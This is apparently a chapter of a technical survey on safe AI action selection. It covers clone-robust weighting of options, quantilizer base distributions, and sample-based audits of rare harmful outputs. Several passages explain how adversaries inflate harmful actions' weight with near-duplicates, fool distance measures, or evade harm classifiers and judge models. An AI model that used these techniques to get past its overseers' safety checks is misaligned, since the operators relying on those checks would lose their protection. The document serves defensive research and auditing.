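In one example, a customer asks about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee. The model Laya-421M assigned a probability of 91 percent to the correct option, card terms, and 3 percent to an option for finding cash machines. After the researchers added five paraphrases of the cash-machine option, the probability of card terms fell to 17 percent, and the six cash-machine options had a combined probability of 82 percent.

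On 100 four-option questions, the model's accuracy fell from 88 percent to 70 percent with three paraphrases of a wrong option and to 56 percent with five. Adjusting the softmax temperature, a standard way to correct overconfident models, made no difference because it doesn't change which option ranks first.

Their correction gives each option a weight of

exp(zᵢ/T) / cᵢ, where cᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ^γ.

Here zᵢ is the model's score for the option, T is the temperature, and cᵢ is the size of the option's crowd, including itself. Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of two options, and it counts as zero below a threshold. The exponent γ (unrelated to the base distribution) makes partial similarity count for less. Exact copies together have the same weight the original would have alone, provided that no other option is similar enough to count.

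On Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, a model that scores each option separately, the correction raised accuracy from 63 to 87 percent with three clones and from 57 to 74 percent with five. It did not change accuracy without clones, which was 96 percent. On a second set of questions, about banking, the correction raised accuracy with five clones from 43 to 51 percent but lowered accuracy without clones from 75 to 72 percent.

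Some paraphrases must have scored higher than the wrong option they copied, because crowding alone cannot explain the original fall in accuracy on this model. Accuracy depends on which option scores highest. The model scores options separately, so an identical copy of a wrong option would get the same score as the original and could never overtake the right answer. The correction helps by penalizing every option in the crowd, including those that scored too high.

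This matters for an agent that samples, because its choice depends on the group's total probability rather than on which option ranks first. With five clones, the correction lowered the wrong group's average total only from 49 to 45 percent, even though accuracy rose by 17 points. A quantilizer that used these probabilities as its base distribution would have gained little protection.

The correction failed on Laya-421M, which reads all the options together and whose internal representation of each one depends on the others. In 32 of the 100 questions, the model chose correctly without clones but scored a clone above the right answer when there were five clones, and the correction fixed none of these errors.

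The model scored the clones 1.19 higher than the right answer on average. Dividing the weight of six identical options by six lowers each score by ln 6, or about 1.79, which would have closed the gap in 26 of the 32 cases. But reading the clones also changed the model's representation of the right answer, making it more similar to the clones. The right answer's average crowd size was 6.60, compared with 5.21 for the clones, so the correction lowered its score more.

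Ahmmed and Tuhin then stopped the options from influencing one another inside the model and trained a small add-on to compensate. With five clones, accuracy rose from 56 to 74 percent, and the wrong group's total probability fell from 49 to 5 percent. But accuracy on questions without clones fell from 88 to 78 percent, because comparing options directly helps the model choose. Their final system switches to the modified version only when two options have similar wording. In the tests, it switched for every cloned question and none of the originals, so accuracy on the originals stayed at 88 percent.

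The improvement from 56 to 74 percent is somewhat uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. With only one or two clones, the unmodified model was more accurate, and on the banking questions the gain was 3 points instead of 18. A third model, Jeva-4B, fell from 32 to 13 percent on a harder set of tasks, and the crowd correction did not help it. The researchers did not try the internal change on that model.

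### Weighting by territory

Near-duplicates can also distort the scores that an agent uses to rank actions. The standard way of training a reward model on human comparisons assumes that a person prefers x to y with probability

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

and looks for the rewards r that best fit the choices, with a penalty on large rewards. The resulting ranking is the same as ranking responses by their average win rate, which is why the method behaves like Borda's rule.

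Procaccia and colleagues use an example in which people's tastes differ to prove that it is not robust to near-copies. Response a beats b 64 percent of the time, b beats c 64 percent of the time, and c beats a 55 percent of the time. Counting each response as tying with itself, a has the highest average win rate, 53 percent, and b has 50 percent. If someone adds an exact copy of c, which b usually beats and a usually loses to, b's average rises to 53.5 percent and a's falls to 51 percent.

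They fix this by giving each response a weight and multiplying each comparison by the weights of both responses. They place responses in a space of features, and a response's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response on the list. Exact copies split one share equally. In the example, if a, b and c each start with a third of the space, adding a copy of c leaves c and its copy with a sixth each, and a still leads by 53 percent to 50.

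Procaccia's group proves that the weighted method is robust to adding a response similar to an existing one. For any list and any tolerance, adding one response close enough to an existing one changes every learned reward by less than the tolerance, and the two similar responses get rewards within the tolerance of each other. The proof assumes that each person's preferences change gradually across the space and that the developers have enough comparisons of every pair to know the true win rates.

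This guarantee is weaker than it sounds against an adversary who adds many variants, because the theorem covers one addition at a time. In the proof, the distance that counts as close enough shrinks as the smallest territory shrinks, so each near-copy can weaken the guarantee for the next one.

Procaccia's group also ran a test with descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of reader with different tastes. Adding a fourth topic, restaurants, which is close to food, changed the standard method's top-ranked topic from romance to art. The weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. The group stresses that this is one constructed case and does not show how common the problem is in real training data.

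A designer could also use territories directly as a base distribution, but then an adversary could gain by spreading variants out. Suppose three actions are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, with territories of 37.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. Adding a variant of the action at (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) raises the pair's total to 42 percent, with 39.5 percent for the new variant and 2.5 percent for the original.

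An adversary can use this effect to shrink a good action's share. Suppose an agent's only option is an honest payment of $5,000, amounts can range from $0 to $10,000, and distance depends only on the amount. A fraudster then adds payments of $4,999 and $5,001 to another account. The honest payment's share falls from the whole range to the amounts between $4,999.50 and $5,000.50, which is 0.01 percent of the range.

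### Fair shares and fixed totals

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize territory weights for giving near-duplicates such different shares. They also object that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of which space to divide. They ask for weights with five properties:

- Every option has some weight.
- Options in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
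- Near-duplicates have nearly equal weights.
- Moving the options slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-duplicate of an option barely changes the weights of options at least a distance α away from it.

One might also want a group of near-duplicates to get the same total weight as a single option, however many there are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with the third property. Take three actions close together and a fourth far away. The three should count as one action and get half the weight in total. If two of the three are almost identical, that pair should also count as one action within the group. The pair and the third action then get a quarter each, so each action in the pair gets an eighth. If we shrink the whole group, the action with a quarter of the weight can be as close as we like to one with an eighth.

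They therefore give up the fixed total and keep the fair shares. For a quantilizer, the total matters more, since the limit on harm is γ(H)/q. But a designer who gives up fair shares lets an adversary crowd out honest actions. The fifth property partly substitutes for a fixed total, because near-copies of a harmful action can take little weight from actions more than α away, though they can still take weight from harmless actions nearby.

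Their construction treats every point in the space as a voter with one vote, which it splits equally among the options within some radius. An option's weight is its share of all the votes. On the line of payments, suppose the radius is $500, with one honest payment of $2,000 and one fraudulent payment of $9,000. Each gets the votes from a $1,000 stretch, so each has half the weight. If the fraudster adds closely spaced variants that cover a stretch of width W, the fraudulent share becomes

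(1,000 + W) / (2,000 + W).

That is 52 percent when W is $100 and 67 percent when it is $1,000, however many variants there are.

Spreading out is far more effective when actions have many features. In a space with 1,500 dimensions, a typical size for the lists of numbers that represent text, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart overlap in only about 5 percent of their volume, so a single slightly altered variant would nearly double the group's weight.

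Calculating the construction's weights exactly may require checking up to 2ⁿ overlapping regions for n options, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling. Their proofs cover only straight-line distance.

### Averaging over every threshold

The method in the 2026 follow-up by Berriaud and colleagues works with any distance measure and can be computed exactly. For each threshold between 0 and α, it links every pair of options within that distance. Options with exactly the same links, counting each option as linked to itself, form a class. Every class gets the same total weight, which its members share equally. An option's final weight is its average weight over all the thresholds.

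This rule does not merge chains of similar variants. In the row of payments from $100 to $9,000, a threshold of $100 links each payment to its neighbours, but no two payments have the same neighbours, so none merge. The only single threshold that variants could sit just outside is α.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on how much weight an adversary can gain by adding near-copies. Suppose the list has n options, and an adversary adds any number of variants within distance ρ of a target. If all thresholds count equally, the combined weight of the target and its variants is at most the original weight of everything within α of the target, plus 2n²ρ/α. With 100 options, the added term exceeds 100 percent once ρ is above α/20,000, so the proof offers little protection for a list of that size.

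The simulations were more encouraging. An attacker added 20 variants to a feed of 26 posts, which gave the campaign nearly half the feed under equal weights. The averaging rule cut this to about the share of a few independent posts. In other simulated feeds, the campaign's share leveled off at roughly a constant multiple of ρ/α as the attacker added more variants. The rule also lowered the weight of six similar posts from independent users, because the distance measure could not distinguish them from a campaign.

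That may still be too much for a quantilizer. At thresholds below about 2ρ, the variants count as separate options, and enough of them will hold nearly all the weight. At higher thresholds, they count as one option. Suppose there are also 99 harmless actions, all more than α from one another and from the harmful group. If ρ is 5 percent of α, the harmful group gets about 10 percent of the weight from the low thresholds and 1 percent from the rest, or about 11 percent in total. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent is then certain to choose a harmful variant if that group has the top score. To keep the chance of harm below 20 percent, ρ would have to be less than about 0.5 percent of α.

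An adversary can also place variants more than α apart, so that they count as fully separate. Berriaud and colleagues reply that posts this different may no longer reinforce the same claim. This reply does not apply to dangerous actions, since stealing $8,000 is nearly as bad as stealing $9,000 even if the two are more than α apart.

### When an unusual action gains weight

All these methods shift weight from crowded options to isolated ones. Harmful actions are often unusual, so they can gain weight even if no one adds a copy.

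To compare the methods, suppose a list contains 99 ordinary payments of $1,010, $1,020 and so on up to $1,990, and one fraudulent payment of $9,000 with the top score. We use the difference in amount as the distance and leave scores out of the base weights.

| Method | Base weight of the $9,000 payment | Chance of harm, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every payment | 1% | 10% |
| Averaging over thresholds up to $1,000 | 3% | 32% |
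| Voters within $500 | 34% | 100% |
| LESS, with a bell-curve width of $500 | 43% | 100% |
| Territory, for amounts from $0 to $10,000 | 45% | 100% |

Averaging over thresholds does best here because the ordinary payments are far enough apart to stay separate at most thresholds. If they were all within $10 of one another, each of the four graded methods would give the fraudulent payment about half the weight.

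That may be reasonable for news feeds or for predicting which route a person will take, where distinct options should count separately. It is a bad way to set a base distribution because, like removing duplicates, it ignores how rarely trusted people choose an action.

A designer with records of trusted behaviour could set probabilities from those records and use similarity only to divide them among similar variants. An isolated action would then keep its low recorded frequency, but the division would be only as good as the distance measure.

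### Attacking the distance measure

Someone who knows how a system measures similarity can look for variants that fool it, and adding copies may be enough. Ahmmed and Tuhin found that Laya-421M's raw representations gave even unrelated options an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for clones. A common fix is to subtract the average representation of the options on the list. But with five clones added, the cloned group made up six of the nine options and dominated that average. Subtracting it removed most of what the clones had in common, and their similarity fell to 0.19, too low for a threshold of 0.5 to detect them.

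Subtracting a fixed average, calculated in advance from separate questions without clones, solved this problem. Clones then had an average similarity of 0.93, and unrelated options averaged 0.46, just below the threshold. Another weakness is that the switch in the final system compares wording, so a paraphrase that shares no words or parts of words with the original might get past it. The researchers did not test any such paraphrases.

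A coarse test of sameness can confuse the supplier's payment with the fraudster's, and this error does more damage when the fraudster can add variants. Suppose the honest payment of $5,000 has a base probability of 30 percent, and the distance measure compares only amounts. A fraudster submits 99 payments to another account, each within a dollar of $5,000. If near-duplicates share the 30 percent equally, the fraudulent payments together get 29.7 percent and the honest one keeps 0.3 percent.

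## Measuring whether a built system resists splitting

A merging rule that works in theory can still fail when implemented. The check for whether two options are the same may miss paraphrases, the model may score an option differently when copies of it are also listed, or later code may rescale probabilities that should have stayed fixed. Auditors therefore have to run the clone test on the finished system, using both exact and inexact copies. They must also estimate how likely the system is to choose from the harmful group in the first place, which takes far more samples than the clone test.

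### Inserting variants

The audit compares the system before and after someone adds variants:

1. Choose several groups of actions, some harmful and some harmless, and run the system in a sandbox where its trades and payments have no effect.
2. Record each group's total base probability, each group's total probability in the final choice, and the cut-off score, which is the score of the boundary action.
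3. Add variants of one group and change nothing else. Start with exact clones, then try paraphrases, then finer subdivisions, such as separate orders for 100 and 101 shares.
4. Record the same quantities again, and repeat with 10, 100 and 1,000 variants.

In the original trading example, adding ten clones of market manipulation, each with its own weight, would raise the cut-off score from 10 to 100 and make manipulation certain. A tester could detect the failure from the final choice alone, but the base probability helps to locate it.

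| What changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The split group's base total rises even with exact clones | Each entry has its own weight |
| The base total rises with paraphrases or subdivisions, but not with clones | The test of sameness is too fine |
| One harmless group loses far more base probability than the others | The test of sameness is too coarse and merges that group with the harmful one |
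| Base totals stay fixed, but the split group's final probability rises | The versions have different scores, or later code rescales the probabilities |
| Splitting a harmless action changes the harmful group's base total | Harmless entries have their own weights, or a similarity correction shifts weight to isolated actions |
| The scores of options that nobody split change | The model reads all the options together |

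Some changes in the final choice are legitimate. For example, dividing the ordinary trade in two may reveal that half of it scores 30 instead of 10. The agent will then choose that half 90 percent of the time and never make the clever trade, but it will still manipulate the market 10 percent of the time. The auditor needs to check that each group's base total stays fixed and that its final probability stays within γ(C)/q.

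How fast the group's odds grow as copies are added also helps identify the fault. If every entry has its own weight, ten times as many copies multiply the odds by ten. Under nested logit with μ at half of β_N, the same increase in copies multiplies the odds by about three. If the odds rise at first and then level off, the system is probably sharing weight according to similarity.

A language model that writes its own actions doesn't choose from a list, so the auditor can't add variants to one. Instead, the auditor can train one model on data that includes extra variants and another on data without them, as in the experiments on repeated text.

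If the software reports its probabilities, the auditor can read the totals directly. Otherwise the auditor has to estimate them from samples, which is hard for rare actions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent requires about 3,700 samples of each system. By the same calculation, telling a rate of one in a million from half that requires about 37 million. Most of the splitting tests are therefore more practical to do on fairly common harmless actions. But a safety filter might treat harmful actions differently, so the auditor should also split a few of those.

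### Counting the group instead of its members

Suppose a harmful action has 1,000 versions, each with a probability of one in a million under the base distribution γ. Together they have a probability of 0.1 percent, so a quantilizer with q = 1 percent could choose one of them 10 percent of the time. In 10,000 samples from γ, about ten would be harmful, probably all different. A report that listed only outputs seen more than once would probably include none of them.

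The solution is to label each sample by its group before counting. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* does this for programs. If a model gives two equivalent programs a probability of 30 percent each, the system counts them together as 60 percent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran into the same problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). In most of their misuse experiments, they measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence because it is quick to compute. They acknowledge that this measure misses the same information in a different word order. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful output across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

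Measuring the group as a whole also takes fewer samples than measuring each version separately. If three million samples contain no harmful action, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the group's total probability is below one in a million. Applying that limit to each of 1,000 versions and adding up the results would show only that the total is below 0.1 percent.

### How many samples a clean result needs

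Suppose the operators want harm in at most 1 in 10,000 choices, and q is 1 percent. Since Q(H) ≤ γ(H)/q, a γ(H) of at most 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, is enough.

If γ(H) were exactly p, the chance that N independent samples from γ would all be harmless is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 percent when

N ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p,

so ruling out anything above one in a million takes about three million samples without a harmful one. Smaller tests establish much less. As Kaur notes, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used safety benchmark, only limits the rate to 0.57 percent. With q at 1 percent, the quantilizer could still do harm 57 percent of the time.

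A safe system can also fail this test. If γ(H) is one in ten million, well within the requirement, three million samples still have a 26 percent chance of including a harmful one. The auditor would then need about 4.7 million samples in total, with no more harmful ones, to establish the same limit.

The computing time depends on the model and on how many situations the auditor tests. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models (2025)* reports that drawing one million samples for each of 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. At that speed, three million samples would take about 20 hours for one situation and six weeks for 50. With 50 situations, some of the limits will probably be wrong if each has only 95 percent confidence. To be 95 percent confident in all of them at once, the auditor would need about 6.9 million samples per situation.

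One could instead test many situations with a few samples each, to limit the average risk. But test situations often come in families of paraphrases, which provide less information than independent situations. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, three million samples are equivalent to about 880,000 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation.

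The number of samples required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box (2026)* proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value, and acknowledges that the result is very conservative. Even if no sample were harmful, it would take about 1.5 trillion samples to bound the probability of harm at one in a million with this inequality.

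The auditor could also test the agent's final choices. About 30,000 harmless choices in a row would directly put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of harm. If the agent draws 100 candidates for each choice, this still takes three million draws, but someone has to check only 30,000 actions for harm. However, the result holds only for the current scores, so it would miss a harmful group that ranks below the cut-off for now. Sampling from γ covers that case.

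### Proving that harm is at least this likely

A search can find rare harmful responses that sampling would miss. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's possible responses to one prompt as a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. A branch's probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens along it. The search favours likely branches whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful responses. Once a partial response counts as harmful, so does every continuation, so the search adds the whole branch's probability to a running total.

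That total is a proven lower bound on the probability of harm, even if the search chooses its branches poorly. It also adds up the probabilities of different versions of the same harm. In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the best ways to rob a bank. At one setting, the search gave a lower bound of 1.3 in a million on the chance of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10 percent. An agent whose γ(H) had this lower bound would fail the one-in-a-million requirement.

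The method cannot show that a system passes, because the search may have missed harmful branches. To prove that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, it would have to find harmless complete responses that account for 99.9999 percent of the probability. Nazeri and colleagues get their upper limits from sampling instead, which requires the usual large number of samples.

The lower bound also depends on what counts as harmful. Several of the experiments counted a response as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. This method misses harmful variants that avoid those words, which makes the bound weaker but still valid. False alarms are worse, because counting refusals that mention a listed word could make the bound too high.

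### Predicting when the first harmful response will come

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate how many responses a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. A lower bound on this number puts an upper limit on harm. They train a second model to predict the number from the prompt, then use separate prompts to adjust its predictions so that the bound holds for a chosen share of cases, such as 90 percent. The method remains valid if successive responses depend on one another, but new prompts must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

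The test ran Llama 3.2 1B on about 99,000 sentence openings from a collection designed to measure toxic language. It took about 30 million responses, and the bounds held close to 90 percent of the time.

But the 90 percent is an average over prompts, so it isn't guaranteed for every subgroup. The bound could fail for all the prompts in some dangerous tenth and hold for the rest, and an adversary would look for that tenth. The researchers also drew too few responses in the test to meet the requirement here, at most 2,400 per prompt. Even if the 90 percent applied to each prompt separately, and responses were independent, a bound of 2,400 would only limit the chance of harm to about 1 in 23,000 per response. Reaching one in a million would take a bound of about 105,000.

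An automatic toxicity classifier labeled responses as safe or unsafe. If it misses a harmful variant, the system appears safer than it is, so missed variants are a more serious problem here than for a lower bound.

### Estimates that are not bounds

Importance sampling tests an altered version of the system that produces harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the difference. If the altered system produces a certain harmful output 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

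Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model's top choice would be a particular token on random inputs of a given type. The true probabilities, which they determined from about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then compared methods that were each limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates how often those values would fall in the range that produces the token.

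Neither method gives an upper or lower bound. The target was a single token, so there was no classifier to evade, but the same harm expressed with another token would not have counted. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could judge broader kinds of behaviour, but this would reintroduce a classifier that could be evaded.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but it can easily miss variants. Suppose a harmful action has ten equally likely versions and the altered system makes only one of them common. Most tests will find only that version, so the estimate will usually be about a tenth of the true total. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and gives an estimate of zero. They suggest that a cautious audit may do better with Wu and Hilton's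 main extrapolation method, which tends to overestimate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to whole responses from larger models. They made a model less safe by adjusting its internal activations, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on a judge model, which they acknowledge a capable misaligned system could evade.

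They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of harm. The model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for a rewrite with much the same meaning. An auditor should therefore paraphrase the situation as well as the actions.

Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, first find the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, then search similar prompts for more extreme responses, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. Six stages with a probability of 10 percent each would give one in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. However, they measured excessively long or repetitive responses, which vary by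 degree. A payment either goes to the fraudster or doesn't, so there may be no intermediate stages to follow. Their probabilities also apply to an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability (2026)* instead uses a method that learns which inputs are likely to cause failures and samples those more often. It reports a standard error of about 1 percent of the estimate for models that fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times. Those failures are at least 100 times as common as the harm considered here.

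Forecasting can estimate risk for more queries than were tested. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, fitted a trend to the ten highest values and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of worst-case misuse, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, so its forecasts are not upper bounds. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, which would not hold if an adversary added new variants. In a smaller test, the researchers looked for a keyword anywhere in the response instead of one exact sentence. This catches many rewordings, but not those that avoid the keyword.

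### Checking the classifier

Except when the target is an exact output or a simple measurement such as length, these methods need something to decide which outputs are harmful. If a classifier misses a share m of the harmful group's probability, a clean result on N samples only limits γ(H) to about

3/(N(1 − m)).

A classifier that misses half of the harmful actions doubles the number of samples needed, from three million to six million, and one that misses 99 percent raises the number to 300 million.

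The auditor can estimate m by planting known harmful variants among the samples and counting how many the classifier misses. Kaur recommends a similar check for safety tests in general, using a model known to have the dangerous ability. The planted variants should include paraphrases and subdivisions written by someone trying to get past the classifier, because an average over ordinary examples may greatly underestimate m. If an adversary finds a version that the classifier always misses and moves the group's whole probability to it, m becomes 1 and no number of clean samples can put a limit on that probability.
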